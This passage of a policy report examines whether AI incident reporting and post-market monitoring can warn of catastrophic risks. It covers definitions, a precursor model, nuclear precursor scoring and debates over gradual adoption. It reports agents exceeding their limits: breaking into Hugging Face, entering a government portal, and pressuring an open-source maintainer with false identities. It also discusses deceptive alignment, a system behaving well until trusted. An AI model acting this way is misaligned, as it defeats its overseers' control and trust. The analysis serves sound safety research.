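# Incident reporting and post-market monitoring as early warning of catastrophic AI risks

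## What early warning means, and for which AI risks

Incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and passing the record to people who can learn from it or act on it. Post-market monitoring is the broader practice of collecting and studying data on an AI system after its release, whether by its provider or by others. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have relied on incident reports for decades, and governments have begun to require them of AI companies. Few people dispute that they are useful for everyday harms. It is harder to say whether data on AI in operation can reveal a rising danger before the first catastrophe, or whether they only reflect harms that grow with the number of users.

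A chatbot may sometimes respond badly to a person in distress, for example by going along with a delusion or missing a plain hint of suicide. Each bad exchange hurts one person and perhaps a family. The total harm is the number of such conversations, multiplied by the share that go wrong and the average damage per failure. If, for illustration, one conversation in a million ends badly, ten million conversations produce about ten victims and a billion produce about a thousand. Whoever collects the first ten cases will know a good deal about the rest before they happen.

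As long as no model can supply the skill that a small group lacks to carry out a biological attack, or a cyberattack on a power grid, the number of people using AI hardly matters. Once a model can supply it, one group with one account is enough, and there may be no smaller attacks to give warning before a catastrophic one.

The chatbot case is an adoption-scaled risk, meaning that its total harm grows roughly with the number of people or organisations using AI. The attack is a threshold-triggered risk, which appears once a system has a certain capability, even if very few people use the system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists mental-health harm and catastrophic misuse side by side among the harms that traditional safety science did not anticipate, though monitoring for them would require quite different methods.

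Many risks are both threshold-triggered and adoption-scaled. An AI agent (a model that can act by itself, for example by browsing the web or running code) can break out of its assigned task only once it is capable enough. After that, each additional agent in use adds another chance of a breakout, and Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, put the number of agent tools in circulation by early 2026 in the hundreds of thousands. The distinction also matters when lawmakers decide whom a rule should cover. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, name two common criteria, the computing power used to train a model and the number of users it reaches. Computing power roughly indicates what a model can do, so it suits threshold-triggered risk better, while the number of users suits adoption-scaled risk.

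### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Much of the field starts from the definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), drafted for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The definitions distinguish incidents from hazards by whether harm has happened. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Hazards include near misses.

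A serious incident is one that causes death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or comparable damage to rights, property or the environment. Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, which is how adoption-scaled harm usually becomes serious. The most severe category on their scale, the AI disaster, is the OECD's nearest term for a catastrophe. It is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

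Others define these terms differently. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. They also define "hazard" more narrowly than the OECD does, as a flaw in the system. The flaw becomes a "situation" once it meets the outside world, and may then produce a near miss or a harm event. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared current definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found the field divided over whether potential harm counts. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes "near harm" events. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" requires actual harm. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires harm too, but also covers certain deception by a model against its developer.

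In October 2026, three US agencies added a term that does not depend on harm. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by one or more agents that compromises the limits an operator has set. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current label for highly capable AI.) The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target. *Key Practices* also defines a control near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

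These definitions can classify the same event differently. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and some safeguards switched off. Agents took unauthorised action in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. The attempt is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, though the AI Incident Database could file it as an incident. It looks like a full control incident under the American definition, since the agent overstepped its limits, but it would not be a "serious incident" under the AI Act.

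The choice of words can affect whether an incident must be reported. Also in July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Californian officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the breach fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

For early warning, it helps to distinguish incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, from near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. A near miss is one kind of precursor, an event that completes part of the causal chain leading to a catastrophe. These definitions don't settle how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether the same failure counts as one incident or many when it recurs across many people or many deployments of one model. For a chatbot with millions of users, the answer could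 change the total a thousandfold.

### Who collects what from whom

Public incident databases collect cases that have already come to light. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes reports from volunteers and researchers, and human editors review each case. The OECD's monitor uses news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. Language models then sort these events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and discard most of them. The OECD expects the monitor to capture only a subset of incidents and hazards. To make records comparable, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a common form for voluntary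 and compulsory reports, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

Mandatory reports are those the law requires companies to send to a public authority, often by a deadline. Wei and Heim (2026, conference version) counted four jurisdictions that had adopted such duties specifically for general-purpose AI (models that serve many tasks) by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. Mandatory reports can include information that no journalist could find out, but companies only have to report incidents that they know about and that meet the legal definition.

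Usage monitoring is a developer's automated or human review of how its models are being used. The developer collects the data from its own customers, and outsiders learn of the results only if the developer shares them. Sidhu and colleagues describe this monitoring in layers. Fast classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs during a conversation, and slower, more expensive ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged. Periodic reviews check pooled logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Developers can also monitor internal use, which is their own use of their models, released or not, including in training and testing. The term "post-market" doesn't fit internal use well, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at the time, and GovAI wants reporting duties to cover training, evaluation and internal use.

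Wei and Heim drew seven dimensions of reporting system design from the literature on nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including nuclear power, aviation and dams.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, industry employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
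| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Action after a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

The level of risk materialisation at which a system accepts reports probably matters most for early warning. A system that accepts only harm events can still give useful warning of adoption-scaled risks, because small harms occur before the total becomes large. But for a threshold-triggered risk, the first relevant report the system receives may be of the catastrophe.

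The policy goal matters almost as much. Wei and Heim found that incident reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people do not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. American aviation dealt with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting scheme that can guarantee anonymity.

### When a warning works

A warning system works only if a sign of the danger exists, someone sees it, someone recognises what it means, and enough time remains to act. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 41% of the time.

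The first victims of an adoption-scaled risk are, almost by definition, an early warning sign. A threshold-triggered risk produces such a sign only if the steps leading to catastrophe can fail or stop short where someone can see it. How often they stop short depends on the escalation probability, the chance that a given precursor becomes a catastrophe.

Early warning also depends on monitoring the right places. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang find this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. A developer's usage monitoring covers only its own service, so it would not detect such a worm. Automated monitors also miss problems within the services they cover. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud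 services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents, although most such faults are not deliberately concealed. They also find no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI.

Incident counts alone are weak evidence of danger. If reports double, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or journalists may have become twice as interested. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that databases cannot measure risk without data on how common the systems are and how often people report their failures. Self-driving cars are an exception because companies must report incidents, and the miles driven measure exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur. According to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), the number of reported incidents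 in the OECD's data is rising while their share of all detected AI-related events stays stable. That is roughly what one would expect if harm grew in proportion to adoption, though detected events are only a loose proxy for use.

Detection lag is the time from an event until someone able to act on it knows of it, and lead time is the time between a warning and the catastrophe it warns of. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, and told the Australian government on 10 September, by e-mail to a public mailbox. The detection lag was therefore at least a month for the company and at least ten weeks for the government. A ten-week lag is tolerable for a harm that builds up over years, but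 it could use up the whole lead time if the agent is still active. Detecting an incident also doesn't lead straight to action. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when a detected incident should go beyond national handling.

People disagree about whether all four conditions can hold for a threshold-triggered catastrophe. Optimists expect agents to exceed their limits in small ways, and attackers to make failed attempts, before a catastrophe occurs, so they think a system that gathers such events quickly and shares them widely can warn in time. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a policy proposal along these lines at a meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026. He proposed an international pilot for incident reporting so that lessons from serious incidents would not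 stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

Sceptics reply that incident reporting and post-market monitoring mostly detect harms that grow with adoption, because those harms produce most of the events. A new model can also enable a few people to cause a new kind of harm while hiding what they are doing. Warning then has to come from sources other than records of use, such as tests before release. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour adverse event reporting, also want policy to draw on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, not only on observed harms.

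## Working out whether a danger would show itself beforehand

Small events warn of a large one when they share a causal path with it, they happen often enough for someone to see a few of them first, and the system stays much the same until the disaster. Seepage through an earth dam meets all three conditions. The water widens the channel through which the dam may later fail, the seepage can continue for weeks, and the dam remains the same structure throughout. A chatbot that gives a few people bad medical advice also meets them, as long as its developer doesn't replace the model.

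Other dangers fail at least one condition. The same model may produce forged bank letters and a recipe for a pathogen, but an analyst who has seen a thousand of the letters learns little from them about the pathogen risk. A plot by a small group may happen only once. A new AI agent has no track record with abilities that its predecessor lacked.

### A simple model of precursors

Suppose precursors arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year. Each turns into a catastrophe with probability q, the escalation probability. If it stays harmless, someone able to act on it detects it with probability d, whereas everybody notices a catastrophe.

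A precursor can then end in one of three ways. It becomes a catastrophe with probability q. It stays harmless and someone detects it with probability (1 − q)d. Or it stays harmless and nobody detects it, which changes nothing, so the calculation can skip it and ask which of the other two outcomes comes first. The odds are the same for every precursor, so the chance that a detected one comes before the first catastrophe is

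(1 − q)d / (q + (1 − q)d)

A warning is only useful if there is time to respond. Catastrophes arrive at an average rate of rq a year, and for events that arrive at random, the chance that none occurs within a reaction time of T years is

exp(−rqT)

In the table, someone detects one in ten harmless precursors (d = 0.1), twenty precursors occur each year (r = 20), and a response takes six months (T = half a year). The last column is the two chances multiplied together.

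| Escalation probability q | Warning comes first | No catastrophe during the reaction time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured r, q or d for any catastrophic AI risk. In the table, with the same detection and reaction time, raising q from 0.01 to 0.3 cuts a warning system's chance of working from four in five to about one in a hundred.

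Better detection helps, up to a point. Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, wants AI developers and deployers to share near misses through a voluntary scheme modelled on aviation's. If such a scheme raised d from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of a warning would rise from 0.91 to 0.98 at q = 0.01, and from 0.19 to 0.54 at q = 0.3. Even perfect detection would only raise it to 0.70 at q = 0.3, because three times in ten the first precursor is the catastrophe. With q = 0.3 and twenty precursors a year, the reaction time would also have to shrink to about six days to give a 90% chance of acting on a warning before a catastrophe.

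The rate r doesn't appear in the first formula, so if twice as many agents are in use and r doubles, a warning is no more likely to come first. Both the warning and the catastrophe come sooner, with less time between them. A very rare danger leaves more time to react. At one precursor every five years and q = 0.3, there is a 97% chance of getting through a six-month reaction time without a catastrophe, but still only a 19% chance that the warning comes first.

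The model also overstates the chance of a useful warning, because it counts a single detected precursor as sufficient. People in charge seldom change course after one odd event. If they need to see three, the chance that all three come before the first catastrophe is 0.75 at q = 0.01 and less than 0.01 at q = 0.3, which is the cube of the single-warning figure in each case.

### When a new model makes the old record misleading

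So far we have assumed that q is constant, but in AI it can change with every release. Suppose that AI agents break out of their test environments about twenty times a year, and that none of the sixty breakouts over three years escalates. If analysts somehow knew of all sixty, they could rule out an escalation probability q above about 5% with 95% confidence. That conclusion would be sound for the agents that produced the record.

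Then a developer releases an agent that can keep the access it gains, whereas older agents soon lost it, and q rises to 0.3. The average wait for a catastrophe is now two months. The new agent's first three breakouts still have about a one-in-three chance of all being harmless. If they are, an analyst who pooled them with the old ones would have 63 harmless events in a row and a lower estimate of the danger than before the release.

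The problem can get worse because a more capable system may also make fewer clumsy mistakes. Suppose the new agent breaks out only five times a year instead of twenty, but q is 0.3 instead of 0.01. Detected harmless precursors fall from about two a year to about one every three years, while catastrophes become 7.5 times as frequent, rising from one every five years to three every two years. Anyone who watched only the number of reports would think safety had improved by more than 80%.

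There are two partial remedies. One is to restart the count with each new model. This avoids assuming that older models' records apply to the new one, but it leaves very little data just when the danger may have jumped. The other is to examine each event and estimate how close it came to disaster. A breakout in which the agent found working credentials for a power company deserves more weight than one in which its access was blocked, even if neither did any harm. The nuclear industry has assessed events this way for over four decades.

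### How nuclear regulators score near misses

In 1978 a review committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse precursors with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 calculation of the chances of reactor accidents. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*. The programme looks for precursors, meaning events that could have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down.

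The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the program works. Plant operators have to report certain failures and shutdowns. Reviewers screen out about 85% of these reports, and analysts run the rest through a risk model of the plant. The model consists largely of event trees. Each tree starts with an upset, such as a loss of outside power, and branches on whether each safety system that should respond works. Some branches end safely and others in core damage.

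To score a real event, the analysts set the failure probability of whatever failed to one. They leave everything else at its normal failure rate, allow for repairs the crew could have made, and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. If the other generator fails to start one time in fifty, and the crew then fails to restore power in time one time in twenty, the event scores one in a thousand.

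The NRC calls this score the conditional core damage probability. It is q, estimated for a single event. When equipment was broken but nothing set off an accident, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They also look for faults that overlapped. For example, a generator that fails its monthly test may have been out of order since the last test it passed. If the plant's other generator was down for maintenance for five days of that month, the analysts pay particular attention to those five days.

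An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress, if it scores at least one in a thousand. In 2024 the agency reviewed 165 reports and found ten precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). One of the ten came from an inspection and had no operator's report. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, but two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a count of events alone would not show where most of the risk lay.

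The early years allow a rough test of the scores' accuracy. The programme's first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The NRC's list of significant precursors includes 36 from before Three Mile Island, and their scores add up to about 0.96. If the scores were right, the industry should have expected about one core-damage accident by the spring of 1979, and it had one, at Three Mile Island.

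This striking match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NRC worked out the scores after the accident and says its early, simplified calculations may have exaggerated some of them. Two events also make up nearly three-quarters of the sum: a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978. Still, the Reactor Safety Study's figures predated the accident, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded from them that, after more than 400 reactor-years of operation in the United States, such an accident was to be expected.

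### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

One earlier event closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. On 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a false signal started to close a valve that supplied water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, according to the analysis sheet in the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*.

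Coolant was now escaping. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to an account held by the NRC. But the operators were watching a gauge that showed the water level in one tank of the circuit, and it rose to its maximum. There seemed to be too much water, so they interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. After 20 minutes according to the President's Commission, or 25 according to the analysis sheet, they realised that the relief valve was open, and they shut a backup valve behind it. The plant suffered no serious consequences.

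Three Mile Island's reactor came from the same manufacturer as Davis-Besse's, Babcock & Wilcox, and on 28 March 1979 its relief valve stuck open too. The two events began almost exactly alike, according to the editor's note to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an essay by Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during its event. At Three Mile Island, though, the leak lasted more than two hours. The operators again trusted the water level and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core uncovered. The President's Commission found that leaving the pumps alone would have prevented core damage, even with the valve stuck open.

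The main difference between the two plants was luck, in that Davis-Besse happened to be running at only 9% of full power. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event would have uncovered the core. In the model's terms, he or she thought q might be above a half at full power. The NRC later scored the event as it happened at one in a thousand. The same sequence of failures can therefore be a minor scare or a likely disaster, depending on a condition unrelated to how well the safety systems worked.

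The Davis-Besse incident met every condition for a good warning. It followed almost the same causal steps as the Three Mile Island accident eighteen months later, people investigated it, and the reactors hardly changed in between. But neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed the lesson on to other plants in time.

The scores would not have singled out Davis-Besse either. Among the 36 significant precursors before Three Mile Island, it shares the lowest score with six others, while Rancho Seco scored 300 times as high. The scores help in deciding how many precursors to worry about, but the most useful information from Davis-Besse was qualitative. It showed that trained operators, faced with this leak, would turn down the pumps that were protecting them. A warning system for AI would need people who read the accounts of individual events as well as a ranking.

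### What the nuclear programme had that AI lacks

The nuclear programme had good data to build on. The law already required plants to report events, the NRC has permanent on-site inspectors, and the penalties for hiding an event are severe, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Even so, he warns against inferring an overall risk trend from the programme's reports, because the NRC kept changing its risk models and its rules for selecting events. AI incident databases are younger and far less strict.

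The reactors also stayed much the same. In its review of the decade to 2024, the NRC found no new ways for components to fail and no change in how likely accident sequences were. An event tree drawn in 2015 still described the plant fairly well in 2024. For AI, analysts would have to redraw the tree with every major model, and the branches that matter most would be those for abilities that no earlier model had.

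Every nuclear event tree also ends inside the plant, where the operator can see the outcome. Many AI catastrophes would happen outside the developer's systems. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used ten cases to test eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They identified a class of incidents in which the developer sees the trigger, such as a model helping someone with a chemical or biological weapon, but cannot see any harm that follows, because it happens elsewhere. Nobody can estimate q from experience without observing both the precursor and its outcome.

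The same exercise included an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, which the researchers treated as a near miss for weapons of mass destruction. Under their own criteria it needed no international response, so it was discarded. In the model, discarding a precursor has the same effect as never noticing it. One case doesn't prove much, though, and other incidents did meet the criteria, including an AI-assisted espionage campaign by a state.

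For some dangers, a rough event tree may still be possible. An agent that takes over computers has to find a way in, gain permissions, move to other machines and avoid defenders, and security teams have long experience of how often each step fails. An analyst could score a breakout by how many of these steps the agent completed and how hard the remaining ones were. The score would be crude, but unlike a count of harms, it could rise before anyone was hurt.

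### Why minor injuries predict deaths poorly

The idea that small accidents predict large ones has an older source in workplace safety. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of every 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor one and one causes a major one. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

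Heinrich's ratio amounts to an escalation probability of about 0.003, but a single ratio doesn't fit every kind of accident. Someone who touches a live high-voltage line is far more likely to die than someone who trips on a loose cable. A site that tapes down its cables will therefore report fewer injuries but hardly reduce its risk of electrocution.

Later evidence supports this worry. In 2013, John Mendeloff and Rachel Burns compared construction across American states and found that states with low rates of non-fatal injury tended to have high rates of death. Part of the reason is probably that employers can leave a sprained wrist out of their records much more easily than a death, in which case a low injury count may even be a bad sign.

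In 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. But personal injuries had different causes, so their rate could improve while the risk of fires and explosions got worse.

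The triangle therefore holds only within a single causal path. Davis-Besse was a precursor of Three Mile Island because the same kind of valve stuck at both plants and the operators made the same mistake, not because both were nuclear incidents. Counting invented legal citations, offensive images and unauthorised hacking in one database total for "AI incidents" repeats the construction industry's mistake. An increase in hacking by agents could be an important sign, but it would not show in a total made up mainly of other incidents.

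### The argument that AI must first prove itself in minor roles

Some people think there will be plenty of warning of dangers from AI because organisations adopt technology slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, with effects that spread over decades and remain under human control.

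They argue that there would be warning, because a system has to perform reliably in less critical decisions before anyone lets it make consequential ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the command too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A robot like that would never get far enough to run a factory, let alone turn the world into paperclips, as the AI does in a well-known thought experiment about misalignment.

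In the precursor model's terms, organisations keep q low while they learn. The many early failures happen where they can't do much damage, and users complain about them. By the time a system reaches a role where a failure could escalate, its owners have either fixed the fault or dropped the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor have evidence for this caution. They compiled a list of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last. The more careless companies lost out. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind Waymo after losing its licence.

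Some of the essay's other examples are less reassuring. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The faulty system got through the filter into a role that was not minor, although people did find the fault and the harm stayed limited. The essay also praises the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market fall in which automated trading probably played a part. But no smaller event had prompted regulators to introduce them before the crash.

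The filter also depends on people noticing failures and tracing them to the right cause. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is easy for a car crash and very hard for social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms do. Those algorithms reached billions of people without anyone first having to prove them harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so the minor-roles argument can hold for only some of them.

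The argument is therefore fairly convincing for accidents in ordinary use, where an organisation chooses to hand over a task and suffers if it goes wrong, but much less convincing for catastrophes that don't depend on anyone's decision to trust the system.

#### Sudden gains in capability

A system may do well in a minor role and then be replaced by a new version with very different abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods can improve suddenly, but argue that a better method has no large effect until people have built applications around it and changed how they work, which takes years. They also expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when AI begins to improve itself out of control.

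This is a good reply to people who expect the whole economy to change overnight, but it works less well once the applications exist. A company may spend three years learning to trust an AI agent with its servers, and the developer can then replace the model behind that agent in an afternoon. The new model takes over the same role, even though the company's trust was based on the old model's record. A careful company would put the new model through another trial period, but that means paying for checks that seem unnecessary, especially if the previous five upgrades went well.

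The reply also assumes, as the essay states, that the danger comes mostly from deployment. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and no customer had given them any role. A model may first be given a consequential role inside the company that makes it.

#### A single malicious user

Terrorists can use a system without years of evidence that it is reliable, because they need it to work only once. The slow pace of adoption by hospitals and banks therefore gives no protection against them.

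Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive e-mail looks the same to a model whether the e-mail is for marketing or for fraud, but e-mail filters, browser protections and staff training can stop the fraud whatever the model does. For biological weapons, they would put the checks where people buy materials. They also want defenders to have strong AI, so that defenders can find weaknesses before attackers do.

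These defences could also improve early warning. A company that screens orders for dangerous genetic material sees attempts that the AI developer never hears of, and each order it blocks is a detected precursor. More defences also lower q, since an attacker has to get past all of them. This works well for fraud, because there are so many attempts that defenders can learn from the failures.

Biological attacks differ from fraud mainly in that far fewer people would attempt them. If there were one serious attempt every five years, with q at 0.3 and d at 0.1, defenders would detect a harmless attempt about once in 70 years, while an attack would succeed about once in 17. To do better, defenders would have to detect more of the attempts or make each one more likely to fail, before they had any experience to learn from. The reply therefore gives good reasons for building defences now, but it doesn't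 show that the danger would be visible beforehand.

#### A system that behaves well until it has power

The minor-roles argument assumes that a bad system will behave badly when the stakes are low. But a system that understood its situation might behave well only until people trusted it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Its good record could then contribute to a catastrophe by persuading people to give it more important roles.

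Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is dangerous, and it then does 50 small jobs without a fault. If a dangerous system shows a fault in one job out of ten, the clean record lowers the probability of danger to about 0.03%. If it shows a fault only once in a hundred jobs, the probability is still about 3%. If it never shows a fault while the stakes are low, the probability stays at 5%, however many small jobs it does.

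Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem but not a "ticking time bomb". Developers already test for it. They can also examine the inside of a model, which nobody can do with a dishonest employee, and better AI helps to detect deception as well as to carry it out. If a deceptive system gets through, it still has to overcome the same outside defences as a human attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

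Deception has already shown up in leading AI models, as the essay acknowledges, and this counts in their favour. Systems that deceive badly will probably come before systems that deceive well, and the bad deceivers are precursors in the full sense, because they share a causal path with the danger and can be frequent enough to study. But each new AI model may be a little better at hiding what earlier ones revealed, whereas the asteroid did not change course while astronomers were measuring it. If so, d would fall as q rises in the precursor model. Tests that look inside the AI model are the best answer, because they don't rely on the system making a mistake in front of its users. How well they will work on more capable systems is an open question, and the essay says their usefulness depends on how people design the systems and how much they invest in the research.

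Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they describe the median outcome, leave out military AI and do not assign probabilities to their predictions. Someone could accept their account of the most likely future and still want a warning system for less likely ones.

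## Reading incident databases without mistaking growth in use for growth in danger

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents around the middle of 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries in total, although both rely mostly on news articles. Much of the gap comes from how they gather their material.

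The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit whatever they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts. Human editors combine submissions about the same event into one incident.

The OECD's monitor uses software to group articles into incidents, comparing articles within a rolling four-day window. The software may count an article that appears later as a separate incident, so the monitor can record one death when it happens and again when the family sues. Mengesha and colleagues also found entries that describe no single event, such as articles about a general trend or a possible weakness.

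The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and sorts them under two schemes, which Sidhu and colleagues describe. One classifies causes by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. The other groups harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The tracker's total follows the database's, so a rise in both is only one piece of evidence. The database also hosts several such schemes, on the view that reasonable people may classify an incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

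### What a raw count mixes together

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use an AI system 100 million times in a year, one use in a million does harm, and a tenth of the harms reach an incident database. The database gains ten incidents that year. The next year, people use the system 400 million times and only one use in two million does harm, but journalists report more of the harms, so a fifth of them reach the database. It gains 40 incidents, four times as many as the year before, even though each use is half as likely to do harm.

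The OECD's introductory page *AI Incidents* describes an "exponential increase in AI incidents". Incidents would also increase exponentially if use did and nothing else changed.

The share of harms that gets recorded is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles a harm must clear to be recorded. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If 70% of the harms that reached each hurdle cleared it, only about 12% would clear all six.

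Some harms are far more likely than others to reach an incident database. A chatbot's shocking reply to an English speaker can go viral within hours, whereas a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a poor country may never make the news. Governments may also keep terrorism-related incidents secret for national security reasons. This could hide failed attempts at mass murder, which are among the precursors an analyst looking for early warnings would most want to know about.

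### Self-driving cars as a test of the method

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a public database against a much fuller record. California requires all companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year, with penalties if they don't. Chen and colleagues compared these official reports with 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which date from July 2014 to February 2025 and are based on 565 media reports.

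Reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event. The curve the researchers fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. Even a 17-day delay is too long for a danger that unfolds in days.

The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions. The monthly counts were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant, so late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

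Chen and colleagues then borrowed an idea from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete case numbers. They defined six phases in the life of a type of incident, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and assigned each month to a phase, once from the database and once from the official record. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

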